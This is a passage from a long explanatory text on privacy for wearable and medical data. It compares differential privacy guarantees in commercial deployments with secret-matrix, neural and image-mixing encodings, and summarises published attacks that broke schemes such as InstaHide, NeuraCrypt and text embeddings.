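4. It sends the list and the number of the hash function. The server adds up the lists from all phones and corrects for the expected number of flips.

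A typical report has about 122 false marks, and the true mark is missing 12% of the time. The exponent is ε/2 because the lists for two different emojis differ in two positions, and each position contributes a factor of e^(ε/2). In one variant, each phone sends only one bit.

A guarantee is easier to judge as a limit on what the coordinator can come to believe. In the table below, the last column takes something the coordinator thinks has a 1% chance of being true, and shows how high that chance could rise at most after one period's reports. The values of ε are from Ted's list:

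| Data | ε | Period or unit | A 1% suspicion could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in Windows apps (Microsoft) | 1.672 | six hours | 5% |
| Types of health data used (Apple) | 2 | day | 7% |
| Emojis (Apple) | 4 | day | 36% |
| Websites that drain energy or crash (Apple) | 8 | day | 97% |
| New words on Gboard (Google), local | 10 | word | 99.6% |
| New words on Gboard (Google), central | 0.32 | word | 1.4% |

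Ted lists an ε of 16 per day for Apple's word suggestions. Apple's public overview, *Differential Privacy*, gives an ε of 4 per report and at most two reports a day, for a daily total of 8. The two figures may come from different versions of Apple's settings.

### The dispute over large values of ε

The short periods in the table make the guarantees look stronger than they are. Microsoft's ε covers six hours, so it can add up to 6.7 over a day. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found the same problem at Apple, which limited the loss for each item, but the daily loss exceeded accepted values and the loss over a device's lifetime might have no limit. Adding up ε gives only an upper limit, and tighter accounting can lower it. However, *Pool Inference Attacks on Local Differential Privacy* (2022) shows how an attacker can use one user's repeated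 noisy reports to infer which group of items the user prefers, such as the news sites of one political camp.

Apple replies that its values are consistent with those proposed by researchers, and that users have further deniability because different emojis share a position. It concedes that many reports from one user could in theory reveal her activity. Its main defence is that it couldn't tell the reports came from one user, because devices attach no identifier and Apple's server immediately discards the IP addresses, breaks the links between reports and shuffles them.

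These steps should protect users from an Apple analyst who sees only the totals. They don't protect users from Apple itself, because its server receives the IP addresses before discarding them. Against Apple, users have only the local guarantee. Local noise was supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the server, but at an ε of 8 a day it largely fails to do so.

*Passive and active attackers in noiseless privacy* objects that differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows too much. Defenders of large values can also cite this objection, but it is weaker for local noise, because only a wearer's own noise hides her answer. A coordinator can therefore analyse her report without knowing anything about the other wearers.

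A fairer defence is that ε alone is a poor measure of privacy. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) points out that other decisions, such as the choice between central and local noise, also strongly affect privacy. Google improves text selection on Android with a design that depends on an honest-but-curious server, and Ted reports an ε "in the hundreds" for it. At that level the formal bound guarantees almost no privacy, so any real protection comes from the rest of the system.

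Khavkin and Toch found a median ε of 2.7 in commercial deployments, 5.8 in government and non-profit deployments, and 0.1 in academic papers. Products therefore offer much weaker guarantees than the experiments in the literature would suggest. The medians mix central and local noise, so they don't show how well the typical user is protected from the collector. Some organisations chose ε arbitrarily or to keep the data useful, and many disclosed too little for outsiders to check.

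The campaign group Access Now notes that even experts find ε hard to interpret, and urges companies to be open about how their systems work. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026) recounts that Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan proposed a public register of differential privacy deployments in 2019. Harvard researchers have now launched one, according to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*. The US standards agency NIST published Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help buyers and regulators judge claims about differential privacy.

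## Multiplying data by a secret matrix

Adding enough noise to hide a whole heart-rate trace makes the trace useless for training a classifier. A wearer's device can instead mix the readings together using random projection. The device draws a matrix R (a table of random numbers with k rows and d columns) once and keeps it secret. It treats each record as a list x of d numbers and sends the product Rx to the coordinator. Each number in Rx is a different weighted sum of all the readings in the record. The device uses the same R for every record, including those it sends later for inference.

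### A record with two numbers

Suppose a record contains only a heart-rate score and a movement score. Ana's device measures (1, 1) when she sits and (4, 3) when she runs. Her matrix has the rows (2, −1) and (1, 1), so the device sends

- sitting: (2×1 − 1×1, 1×1 + 1×1) = (1, 2)
- running: (2×4 − 1×3, 1×4 + 1×3) = (5, 7)

Anyone who has R can recover the original scores by solving two equations. Without R, the coordinator can't tell whether the scores were (1, 1) and (4, 3) or, say, (1, 0) and (0, 1), because a matrix with the rows (1, 5) and (2, 7) would turn the second pair into the same messages.

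Multiplying records by a secret matrix preserves some relationships between them, whichever matrix is used. Two identical records give identical messages, and if one record is the average of two others, its message is the average of theirs.

### Distances and lengths under a shared matrix

If all participants use the same matrix, the coordinator can compare their records without seeing the original values. A rotation preserves distances exactly. For example, a quarter turn sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1) and (4, 3) to (−3, 4), and the squared distance between the two points is 13 both before and after the turn.

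A Gaussian matrix, whose entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, preserves distances only on average, after division by σ√k. It does the same for inner products, which measure how far two records point in the same direction. Liu, Kargupta and Ryan, in *Random Projection-Based Multiplicative Data Perturbation for Privacy Preserving Distributed Data Mining*, derive limits on the error for records of length 1:

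- variance of the inner product ≤ 2/k
- variance of the squared distance ≤ 32/k

The figure of 32 applies to the worst case, where two records point in opposite directions. In general, the standard deviation of a squared distance is √(2/k) times the squared distance, where k is the number of rows. This is 14% with 100 rows and 2% with 5,000.

Many simple methods use only distances or inner products. *A Survey of Multiplicative Perturbation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* calls them "transformation-invariant". Liu and colleagues reduced 600 control charts from 60 numbers each to 10, then grouped them into six types with an error rate of 4.33%. On a small set of flower measurements, reducing four features to two lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 94.67% to 86.67%.

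The coordinator can also learn from what the matrix preserves. With a Gaussian matrix, the probability of any set of messages depends only on the lengths and inner products of the original records. Rotating all the records in the same way wouldn't change that probability, so the coordinator can't tell from the messages alone which feature is which.

But length can be sensitive. A trace of 100 readings near 70 beats per minute has a length of about 700, compared with about 1,400 for readings near 140. Jiang and colleagues use σ = 1, so the coordinator knows the scale. From a single message of 100 numbers, it could typically estimate the wearer's average pulse to within about 7%, or five beats per minute at rest. The device can prevent this by first scaling every trace to the same length, if the classifier doesn't need the overall level.

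### Separate matrices and collusion

When participants share a secret matrix R, all of them must keep it from the coordinator. If one of them discloses R and it is square, the coordinator can recover everyone's records. If R has fewer rows than columns, the equations for recovering a record have infinitely many solutions, and Liu and colleagues show that with few enough rows the coordinator can't determine any single value exactly.

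That result assumes the values could be any real numbers. In their counterexample, each of three answers is 0 or 1, the matrix is the single row (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), and the message is 0.9, so all three answers must be 1. Records that are mostly zeros are also at risk, because compressive sensing can recover them from relatively few weighted sums. Jiang and colleagues cite the theory of compressive sensing to explain why compressed records remain useful for training, but a coordinator that has the matrix could also use it to try to recover the records.

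In their scheme, each participant therefore draws its own matrix. A colluding participant can then reveal only its own records, but distances between different people's records become meaningless. Suppose Ben has the same scores as Ana, but his matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). His device sends (0, 1) when he sits and (1, 2) when he runs. The coordinator then receives (1, 2) twice, labelled "sitting" by Ana and "running" by Ben.

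Exact collisions are very unlikely in long records, but the categories can still overlap. Jiang and colleagues rely on a neural network to untangle them. If a matrix Ψ turns plain records into useful features, then ΨR⁻¹ extracts the same features from projected ones, because

ΨR⁻¹(Rx) = Ψx

A network can learn ΨR⁻¹ from examples without access to R. This is harder if R shrinks some directions almost to zero, because the network must magnify them again. Gaussian matrices rarely shrink any direction that much. Matrices whose entries take only two values require less computation, but gave lower accuracy in the experiments.

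With 40 participants, the network has to learn 40 such corrections at once. It also can't classify records from a newcomer whose matrix wasn't used in training, so everyone who wants to use the model must first contribute labelled examples.

### Accuracy with many participants

Jiang and colleagues tested the scheme on four tasks:

| Task | No protection | Fewer participants | More participants |
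|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.7% | 96.87% (40) | 86.18% (400) |
| Spam emails | 96.52% | 96% (1) | 83.25% (200) |
| Spoken digits | 98.24% | 95.27% (10) | 86.21% (50) |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 80.6% (1) | lower still |

On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with up to 280 participants. The decline has two causes, more participants and less training data for each, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The total number of images was fixed, so each participant had 1,500 training images when there were 40 participants and only 150 when there were 400. A system with 400 wearers who each contribute plenty of data might do better than 86%.

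Pooling the data improved accuracy despite the different matrices. Average accuracy was consistently lower when the coordinator trained a separate network for each participant than when it trained one network for all. Dividing the images unevenly among ten participants had almost no effect on accuracy, which ranged from 96.17% to 96.33%.

Accuracy on the photographs fell by more than 14 points even with a single participant, so conflicting matrices can't be the reason. Jiang and colleagues attribute the loss to the more complicated patterns that projection creates. Image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, and a random matrix mixes distant pixels together, which probably reduces accuracy more for a photograph of a dog in a garden than for a white digit on a black background.

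Older classifiers were much less accurate on raw images. A support vector machine, which compares records by distance, was about 17.5% accurate on projected digits and 11% on projected photographs, where guessing gives 10%. On spam, it came within 3 percentage points of the neural network. Each spam record was already a list of useful features of the kind a designer might choose, so the classifier had less to learn.

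### The comparison with Laplace noise

Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on images with Laplace noise, and concluded that noise is a poor alternative. The standard deviations in this table follow from a variance they report, on the assumption that the photographs got the same noise as the digits:

| ε | Noise, in grey levels out of 255 | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 86.6% | 75.9% |
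| 18.89 | 20 | 12.86% | not reported |
| 10 | 38 | 11.4% | 59.8% |

How strong the privacy guarantee is depends on whether ε covers one pixel or the whole image. The reported variance at ε = 18.89 is 410. Laplace noise has a variance of 2s²/ε², where s is the sensitivity, so

s = 18.89 × √(410/2) ≈ 270

One pixel can change by up to 255, and a whole digit of 784 pixels by up to 784 × 255 = 199,920. The noise was therefore scaled to a single pixel. For the whole image, "ε = 10" becomes ε = 7,840, which gives no practical privacy guarantee. Noise scaled to the whole image at ε = 10 would have had a standard deviation of about 28,000 grey levels, and no classifier could have learned from the resulting images.

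This also explains why Jiang and colleagues found the noisy images easy to read at ε = 10. They had added only a small fraction of the noise that would protect an image, but they take the result as a sign that differential privacy fails to protect the raw form of data.

The accuracies are harder to explain. Noise of 38 grey levels leaves a digit clearly legible, yet the network was barely better than guessing. Photographs are much harder to classify, but a network still reached 59.8% accuracy on them at the same ε. If the noise had destroyed the information in the images, accuracy on the photographs should have fallen at least as much.

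A failure in training is more likely. Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, 1,135 show a 1, so a network that always outputs "1" scores 11.35%. That is very close to the result at ε = 10, and exactly what Jiang and colleagues report for a method based on randomised response at ε = 3.21. They used a small network for the digits and a 152-layer network for the photographs, and made no special effort to adapt either to noise. They point out that small changes can mislead neural networks, but in the best-known examples an attacker calculated the changes to do this, whereas this noise was random and also present in training.

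Another problem with their comparison at equal error is that it uses the variance of a crude estimate. They suppose that the coordinator has obtained R, which has one row fewer than columns, and put the variance of its estimate at 410 per pixel. With Laplace noise of the same variance, accuracy was 12.86%, compared with 94.82% for the projected images. The variance formula comes from Liu and colleagues, who derived it for an estimate made by multiplying the message by R with its rows and columns swapped. When R has this many rows, that estimate is about as inaccurate as guessing that every pixel is black.

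A coordinator could do far better by solving the equations. It would lose only the part of the image in the one direction that R discards, which is on average 1/d of the image's squared length. A leaked matrix would therefore expose the images almost completely, and the comparison greatly overstates the remaining protection.

### Why a secret matrix has no ε

Differential privacy's ε bound holds whatever the attacker already knows, whereas a secret matrix, like a key, protects data only while it stays secret. The device uses the same matrix for every record, so if it leaks, everything the coordinator has stored is exposed.

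No finite ε applies against someone who knows R, because each record can then produce only one message. The protection against anyone else depends on how much they know about the data. A rotated copy of Ana's records may be just as likely to produce her messages, but the coordinator can rule it out if it contains negative heart rates.

### Attacks that recover the matrix

The easiest attack is for the coordinator to ask for the matrix one column at a time. In the 2012 scheme that Jiang and colleagues criticise, participants project public records on request so that the coordinator can learn how distances between different participants' messages relate to the original distances. If the coordinator sends Ana (1, 0), she returns (2, 1), the first column of her matrix. Sending (0, 1) reveals the second column. For records of d numbers, d such queries reveal all of R. The coordinator can also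 use regression to estimate R from enough ordinary public records and their projections.

Jiang and colleagues allow no such queries, but original records from another source would serve the coordinator just as well. It needs d of them, none of which may be a combination of the others. If it learns that Ana's (1, 2) was (1, 1) and her (5, 7) was (4, 3), it has two equations for each row of R:

- first row: a + b = 1 and 4a + 3b = 5, so a = 2 and b = −1
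- second row: a + b = 2 and 4a + 3b = 7, so a = 1 and b = 1

An attacker with fewer pairs can still recover every record that is a linear combination of the known ones. Heart-rate traces resemble one another, so a modest number of pairs could be enough to approximate the rest well.

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover data without known pairs of original and multiplied records. A standard example is a party where several microphones each record a different mixture of the same voices. The values of a mixture of independent signals usually follow a bell curve more closely than those of the signals themselves, so ICA searches for the weighted sums of the mixtures that follow one least closely. Liu and colleagues mixed four audio signals with a square random matrix and used ICA to recover them well, apart from their order and volume.

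The attack works under these conditions:

- The original features are statistically independent.
- At most one of them follows a normal distribution.
- The device sends at least as many numbers as there are features.

A device can violate the last condition by compressing its records. Liu and colleagues prove that no linear method can isolate even one feature if d ≥ 2k − 1, which means the device sends at most about half as many numbers as the record contains. In their test, two mixtures of the four audio signals revealed none of them. Jiang and colleagues used square matrices in their benchmark, which leaves the data open to this attack. Compressing the digits by a factor of 2.33 would satisfy Liu and colleagues' inequality, and with 100 participants it lowered accuracy only from 95.52% to 92.85%.

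The proof doesn't rule out nonlinear methods. If all the features are independent and none follows a normal distribution, an attacker may still be able to use independent component analysis (ICA) to identify the matrix, up to the order and scale of its columns. Real readings are usually correlated, and ICA then finds the hidden factors behind them instead of the readings. This gives some protection, although a hidden factor such as physical effort might still be useful to a coordinator. The attack also needs many messages made with the same matrix, so mixing all participants' messages over an anonymous network makes it harder.

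*DECOY* (Segalini, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that use side knowledge to help recover the original data. Some use known minimum and maximum values to correct the scale of ICA's results, and others line up the main directions of the rotated data with those of sample records.

### Reconstruction from the range alone

Segalini and colleagues show that an attacker can learn a lot with much less. They consider one data owner who hires a provider to train a model. The inputs are open, but the target, the series of values the model should predict, is secret. For instance, a hospital may want to forecast its confidential admissions from public air-quality data. It encodes the admissions and sends them to the provider with the air-quality data. The provider trains a model to predict the encoded admissions, and the hospital decodes the predictions.

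This is the reverse of the wearable system, where the inputs need protection and participants send the labels openly. DECOY, the encoding that Segalini and colleagues propose, therefore can't replace a wearer's secret matrix, but the first of their attacks also works against rotations and random projections.

That attack assumes an honest-but-curious provider that knows only the range of the targets. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which records differ most. Often this is simply the overall level, such as busy days versus quiet ones, and a rotation turns that direction without hiding it. The provider gives each record a score p, its position along the direction, and stretches the scores to fit the known range from a to b:

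level = a + (b − a) × (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Suppose a hospital admits between 20 and 80 people a day, and three encoded records have scores of −4, 1 and 11. The estimated levels are 20, 40 and 80. PCA doesn't determine which end of the scores is high, so the levels could also be 80, 60 and 20. The provider then uses each level as its guess for the whole record.

The second attack removes added noise. A model trained to predict noisy targets learns their average for each input, and the noise averages out:

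E[target + noise | input] = E[target | input]

The provider can therefore use its own model's predictions as estimates of the secret values. These estimates are accurate only if the inputs predict the targets well, which is also when the data owner benefits most from the model.

Segalini and colleagues divided each attack's squared error by the error from always guessing the middle of the range, so a score of 1 means that no attack helped. On average across four datasets, the best attack scored about 0.67 against random projection, 0.67 against a secret neural encoder called SiloFuse, 0.61 against a secret rotation and 0.05 against added noise. In the first three cases, the attack removed a third or more of the error but did not recover the shape of each record. These three scores somewhat favour the attacker, because the provider had nearly exact limits for the range and the researchers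 chose the better of the two orders for it.

Segalini and colleagues chose the settings of these defences for accurate prediction, which favours weak noise, so the 0.05 is weaker evidence against noise than it appears. The score also reflects the best of several attacks, including reading the noisy values as they are, so it doesn't show how much the provider gained from averaging.

### The five stages of DECOY

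The PCA attack needs one direction to stand out, and ICA needs features that don't follow a normal distribution. DECOY removes both clues before it rotates the data:

1. Centring: the data owner fits a simple linear model to the inputs and subtracts its predictions from the targets.
2. Gaussian reshaping: it changes each remaining value according to its rank, so that the values follow a bell curve.
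3. Whitening: it rescales the records so that they vary equally in all directions and their entries are uncorrelated.
4. Secret rotation: it multiplies every record by the same secret rotation matrix.
5. Radius removal: it divides each record by its length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.

The owner decodes a prediction by multiplying it by the average length and reversing the other stages. Only the fifth stage is designed to discard information, and it discards little when records are long. It adds a relative error of about 6% for records of 8 numbers and 1.6% for records of 32.

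In the ideal case, the reshaped records form a perfectly round Gaussian cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Every possible rotation then gives the provider a different set of targets that fits what it has received. Its guess is the same for all of these sets, so it can't be close to all of them. Averaging the error over all rotations and lengths, Segalini and colleagues prove that for any attack at least one such set satisfies

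mean squared error ≥ Var(Y)

where Y is the target and Var(Y) is the error of always guessing its mean. Without radius removal, the bound is E[Var(Y | R)], where R now stands for the record's length. This can be lower, because the length may reveal something about the target.

The theorem covers a provider that knows the overall distribution of the targets. The alternative targets must have that distribution, but they don't need to have the right relationship to the inputs. A provider that knows from other hospitals how smog affects admissions could reject many of the alternatives, or estimate the admissions from the air-quality data without using the encoded values. The bound is also a worst case over the alternatives, so it doesn't guarantee a large error for the hospital's actual data.

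Real data also fits the ideal only roughly. Ideally, the lengths of 32-number records before the fifth stage would vary by 12.5% of their mean. They varied by 19% in one dataset and 45% in another, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to either.

### How DECOY performed

Segalini and colleagues tested DECOY on recordings of brain activity (FaceDetection and FingerMovements), heart sounds (Heartbeat) and road traffic (PEMS-SF). In each dataset, one channel was the secret target and the others were open inputs. They tried four reshaping methods. With two of these, the ranking method above and a neural autoencoder, no attack that used only the range beat the midpoint guess on any dataset.

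The other two were less reliable. With a variational autoencoder, the attack score fell to 0.79 on Heartbeat. A normalizing flow, a network that its owner can reverse exactly, made some predictions useless. With one type of model, the average prediction error on Heartbeat was 34 times that of guessing the mean, apparently because decoding magnified small errors.

Protection didn't always reduce accuracy. On FingerMovements, one type of model predicted as well with the autoencoder version of DECOY as with SiloFuse, while the attack score rose from 0.68 to 1. Some version of DECOY had the best combined score for privacy and accuracy in seven of eight comparisons.

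Removing stages one at a time showed that most of the measured protection came from discarding the length. With the autoencoder but without this stage, attacks scored 0.73 on Heartbeat and 0.44 on PEMS-SF, and adding the stage raised both scores to 1. The secret rotation made no measurable difference, because PCA finds the main direction wherever it points. The rotation is meant to stop a provider that can use knowledge of similar data to approximate the other stages, but the main tests didn't include such a provider.

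A score of 1 can also mean little if the midpoint is a bad guess. On Heartbeat, the targets occupy a tiny part of their range. An attacker who had seen the targets of two recordings could guess their average and be more than a thousand times as accurate as by guessing the midpoint. DECOY revealed little beyond such typical values, whereas with SiloFuse the attacker could reduce the error by a further factor of six to eight.

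DECOY also failed on FingerMovements when the provider had many known pairs. With original and encoded targets from two recordings, the attack score was about 0.85 for DECOY and 0.12 for SiloFuse. With 128 recordings, it was about 0.02 for SiloFuse and the autoencoder version of DECOY. Like Ana's matrix, DECOY applies the same secret transformation to every record, so a provider with enough examples can learn to reverse it.

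## Encoding data with neural networks and image mixing

Some designers have replaced the secret matrix with a neural network, or with a blend of several images, hoping these would be harder to reverse. The participant sends an encoding, which is a transformed record that a model can use without decrypting it.

### ObfNet

ObfNet, the small network that Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2019, protects images sent to a classifier that already exists. It turns a handwritten digit of 784 pixels into 784 other numbers, which the participant sends in place of the image. The coordinator prepares it in three steps:

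1. It attaches a new ObfNet to the input of its finished classifier.
2. It trains the combination on labelled digits, adjusting only ObfNet's parameters.
3. It sends ObfNet to the participants, who run it on their own devices.

The classifier was 98.98% accurate on plain digits and 98.29% accurate on digits that had passed through an ObfNet with one hidden layer, averaged over ten such networks. Each network takes up 6.01 MB. People could not recognise anything in the output of these networks, but a simpler version without the hidden layer left traces of the digits.

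The privacy argument depends on ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero. Infinitely many inputs can therefore give the same output, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the coordinator can't work out the exact original. But hardly any of those inputs look like digits. The coordinator also knows the weights, so in the simpler ObfNet every positive output gives it an exact linear equation for the pixels. If half the outputs are positive, it has 392 equations for 784 pixels, only about 150 of which are not black in a typical digit. That may be enough to determine the image.

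An easier method is for the coordinator to train a decoder, a second network that turns ObfNet's outputs back into images. This doesn't depart from the protocol. The coordinator trained ObfNet, so it can run it on digits to collect as many input-output pairs as it likes, whereas secret-matrix schemes assume it has no such pairs. Zheng and colleagues suggest sending each participant several ObfNets to choose from at random, but the coordinator could train a decoder for each and keep whichever result looks like a digit.

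Zheng and colleagues didn't test a decoder, so it is unclear how much detail one would recover. But ObfNet's training rewards only correct classification and doesn't penalise the network for passing on details of the image. People can't read the output, but this is a side effect of the training and is little evidence of what a decoder could recover.

### Training against an adversary

Generative adversarial privacy, which Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, proposed, makes privacy part of the training. One network, the privatiser g, alters a reading X to hide a private fact Y, such as a heart condition. Another, the adversary h, tries to guess Y from the altered reading. If L(h, g) is the adversary's average loss, the two play the game

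min over g, max over h: −L(h, g), subject to E[d(g(X, Y), X)] ≤ D

where d measures how far the altered reading is from the original. The adversary tries to make its loss small, and the privatiser tries to make it large without altering readings by more than D on average.

Suppose X records whether a wearer avoids stairs and Y whether she has a heart condition. Half the wearers avoid stairs, half have the condition, and X and Y agree for 90% of them, so an adversary that sees X can guess Y correctly 90% of the time. If the privatiser flips X for a random quarter of wearers, the adversary's accuracy falls to 70%. A privatiser that also sees Y can flip X only where it matches Y, which lowers the accuracy to 65% with the same number of flips.

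A designer who knows these probabilities can calculate the best privatiser. Otherwise, the designer trains the two networks in turn, with a penalty for altering the readings too much. On two simple artificial data models, the trained privatisers matched the calculated optimum.

With real data, there is usually no known optimum to compare with. The game's definition covers every possible adversary, but training covers only a limited set H of networks, and

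max over h in H: −L(h, g) ≤ max over all h: −L(h, g)

Beating the adversary used in training therefore puts no upper limit on what a stronger one could learn.

A newly trained adversary can recover information that an encoder hid from an adversary of the same design during training. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to turn tweets into lists of numbers that predict sentiment but hide the author's race, which had been inferred from dialect and location. At one point in training, the adversary identified race correctly 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing. They then kept the encoder fixed and trained a new network of the same design on the same tweets. It was right 56.0% of the time on those tweets and 59.7% on new ones.

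On another task, a fresh attacker reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training, attackers reached 64.5% on the sentiment encoder and 71.5% on the other, so the training removed some of the information but far from all of it. According to *BLIND* (2022), later methods remove such attributes more effectively. All of them need the designer to name the attribute to hide, so an encoder that conceals a heart condition may still reveal a pregnancy.

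### How InstaHide mixes images

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, took a different approach and hid each image among others. In the strongest version, an encoding combines two private images x with four public images p:

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃p₁ + λ₄p₂ + λ₅p₃ + λ₆p₄)

The λs are random weights that add up to 1. The pixel values are centred on zero, so they can be positive or negative. σ is a list of random plus and minus signs that flips the signs of about half of the pixel values. The participant also mixes the labels of the two private images, using the weights λ₁ and λ₂. For each pass over the training data, it encodes every image again with new partners, weights and signs.

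Accuracy on small colour photographs fell only from 94.8% to 89.8%. Differentially private training managed 72.0% on the same photographs.

Huang and colleagues knew that mixing alone was insecure. A mixture resembles each of the images in it, so an attacker can compare it with the public images one at a time and subtract those that match. They expected the random signs to prevent this and force the attacker to search through combinations of public images. With ten million public images and four in each mixture, there are about 10²⁸ combinations. A network they trained to restore the signs got about a quarter of them wrong. They then published 5,000 encodings as a challenge to other researchers.

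### The attack on InstaHide

Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, solved the challenge without searching through the combinations:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel. This gives the same result whether or not InstaHide flipped the sign, so the flips no longer mattered.
2. They trained a network on encodings of their own to judge whether two encodings shared a private image. It was right 91% of the time.
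3. They ran it on all pairs of the 5,000 encodings and collected those that resembled one another into 100 groups, one for each private image.
4. A second network compared each encoding with four members of a group, which raised accuracy to 96%. They then assigned every encoding to exactly two groups, because each contains two private images.
5. They read the weights from the mixed labels and searched for the 100 images that best explained all the encodings, treating the public images as noise.
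6. A tiny network corrected the colours.

The fifth step resembles solving simultaneous equations. Leave out the public images and suppose that a certain pixel has the value a in one private image and b in another. One encoding mixes them equally and shows −0.4, and another mixes them three to one and shows 0.5. After step 1, the attacker has

½a + ½b = 0.4 and ¾a + ¼b = 0.5

so a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. The real problem is harder because the private values can also be negative and the public images add noise, but the attacker has 5,000 measurements to find 100 values for each pixel.

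The attack took less than an hour and recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images. The challenge did not include the originals for comparison, so Carlini and colleagues obtained them separately by exploiting a weak random-number generator in InstaHide's software.

Changing InstaHide's settings would not have helped much. Mixing in more public images improves the attack, because their average behaves more like simple noise. Encoding each image only once prevents the grouping, but an attacker who has the public images can restore the signs with a generative network and subtract the best matches. In a test with three public images per mixture, Carlini and colleagues identified all three in 69% of cases, and could then recover the private image almost perfectly.

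### Two limits on useful encodings

Carlini and colleagues also proved two theorems about encodings in general. The first covers any method E that encodes a whole dataset. Let S₁ and S₂ be datasets of n records that differ in only one record, which has the same label in both. If models trained on the encodings reach at least 51% accuracy, then for some such pair there is an attacker A with

Pr[A(E(S₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(E(S₂)) = 1] ≥ (0.99 − 2δ) / 3n

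where δ is the chance that training fails to reach that accuracy. The theorem requires at least two different labelling rules that the data might follow.

The proof starts from two datasets with opposite labels. An attacker can easily tell their encodings apart by training a model on each and checking its predictions. Changing one record at a time turns one dataset into the other in three stages of n steps each, so some step must account for at least 1/(3n) of the difference. The three stages keep the labels consistent with a single rule at every step.

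This rules out cryptographic security, which requires the difference to be negligible. For 10,000 records, however, the theorem guarantees a difference of only about 0.003 percentage points. Differential privacy with ε = ln 3 allows a difference of up to 50 points, so it is compatible with the theorem.

The second theorem is stronger but covers only methods that encode records separately from their labels, as InstaHide does. Suppose the same encoding can serve to learn many unrelated yes-or-no labels, each true of half the records, and that models misclassify a share e of encoded records. An attacker receives two random records x₀ and x₁ with the same label, and an encoding of one of them. It can achieve

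Pr[A answers x₀ | x₀ encoded] − Pr[A answers x₀ | x₁ encoded] ≥ 0.99 − e/γ

where γ approaches ½ as the number of labels grows. With e = 0.1 and γ = 0.4, the difference is 0.74, so the attacker picks the right record 87% of the time.

The attacker trains one model for each label, applies all of them to the encoding, and compares the predicted labels with the true labels of x₀. An encoding that supports many predictions about wearers therefore contains enough information to tell Ana's trace from Ben's. For an encoding designed for a single task, a further result shows that either a similar attack exists or somebody could extract an almost perfect classifier from the encoding method.

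In both theorems, the attacker already has the candidate records and only has to recognise one. Neither theorem shows that the attacker could reconstruct a record it has never seen, so a useful encoding might still hide a record's raw form. InstaHide failed to do even this, but the failure came from its particular design.

### NeuraCrypt

*NeuraCrypt* (Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues, 2021) encodes images with a secret key instead of mixing them. The key is a neural network with random weights, which a hospital creates and keeps secret. The network cuts a chest X-ray into 256 patches, transforms each one and adds secret numbers that mark its position. It then shuffles the patches, using a new order for every image. The hospital publishes the encoded image with the diagnosis.

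Models trained on the encodings were as accurate as models trained on the plain images. When two hospitals used separate secret networks and combined their encodings, the average AUROC for five conditions was 0.82, the same as for the combined plain images. Models trained on only one hospital's encodings scored 0.80 and 0.79.

Yala and colleagues proved perfect privacy for an ideal encoder that replaces each image with a random image that has the same label. They stated that this guarantee does not extend to their actual network, which they invited others to attack.

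Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, solved one of the two challenges. They had 14,643 original X-rays and the encodings of the same X-rays in an unknown order, and matched every one correctly in under six hours on a single machine. Their attack built up from a weak clue:

1. A network compared simple statistics, such as the average value, of original and encoded patches. It could tell whether two patches belonged together with up to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.
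2. Combining the patches gave more than 95% accuracy for whole images. This matched only a few per cent of the X-rays correctly, because each encoding had thousands of wrong candidates.
3. The secret position numbers made patches from the same place resemble one another, so the researchers could undo the shuffling and improve the matches.
4. They used the matches to train a copy of the secret network, which could correct any remaining errors.

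By their count, 60 matched images contain enough numbers to determine the secret network's 30 million or so parameters. Anyone who has the network can attack everything the hospital encodes with it.

Yala and colleagues replied that an attacker who already has all the originals has no reason to attack the encodings. In their main challenge, which remained unsolved, the attacker has only the encodings and other hospitals' X-rays. Carlini and colleagues agreed that their attack needs some originals, and that NeuraCrypt was safe for now if a hospital released only encodings. But they pointed out that patients can get copies of their own scans, and that a later attack would expose everything already published.

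Matching known X-rays to their encodings is a much smaller breach than reconstructing unknown ones. But a coordinator may well obtain a few dozen of the original X-rays eventually, and if those are enough to work out the key, the encoding offers weak long-term protection.

The ideal encoder is also unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues proved that anyone able to use one could extract an almost perfect classifier from it with only two labelled examples. Building the encoder is therefore at least as hard as solving the diagnostic problem the hospital wanted help with. This doesn't rule out encoders with weaker but still useful guarantees.

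### Recovering text from embeddings

Text is widely encoded as embeddings, each a list of a thousand or so numbers. A company that searches documents by meaning may store only their embeddings. Attacks have recovered steadily more of the text from these lists, even though they look unreadable. According to *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026), researchers recovered keywords and unordered sets of words in 2020, and whole sentences by 2023.

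The best-known attack is Vec2Text, published in 2023. According to *ctELM* (2026), one network makes a first guess at the text. A second network then compares the guess's embedding with the target embedding and revises the guess to bring the two closer, repeating this several times.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) adapted the attack to newer commercial models. With up to five rounds of correction, the attack exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The wrong answers were often close in meaning to the original text. The texts had only 60 to 80 characters, about a third as long as Mira's message to the health chatbot, and longer texts are probably harder to recover word for word.

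An attacker needs access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026). Zero2Text, a recent method, only requires the attacker to submit texts to the model, without any leaked pairs or training. A coordinator that supplies the embedding model can always do this.

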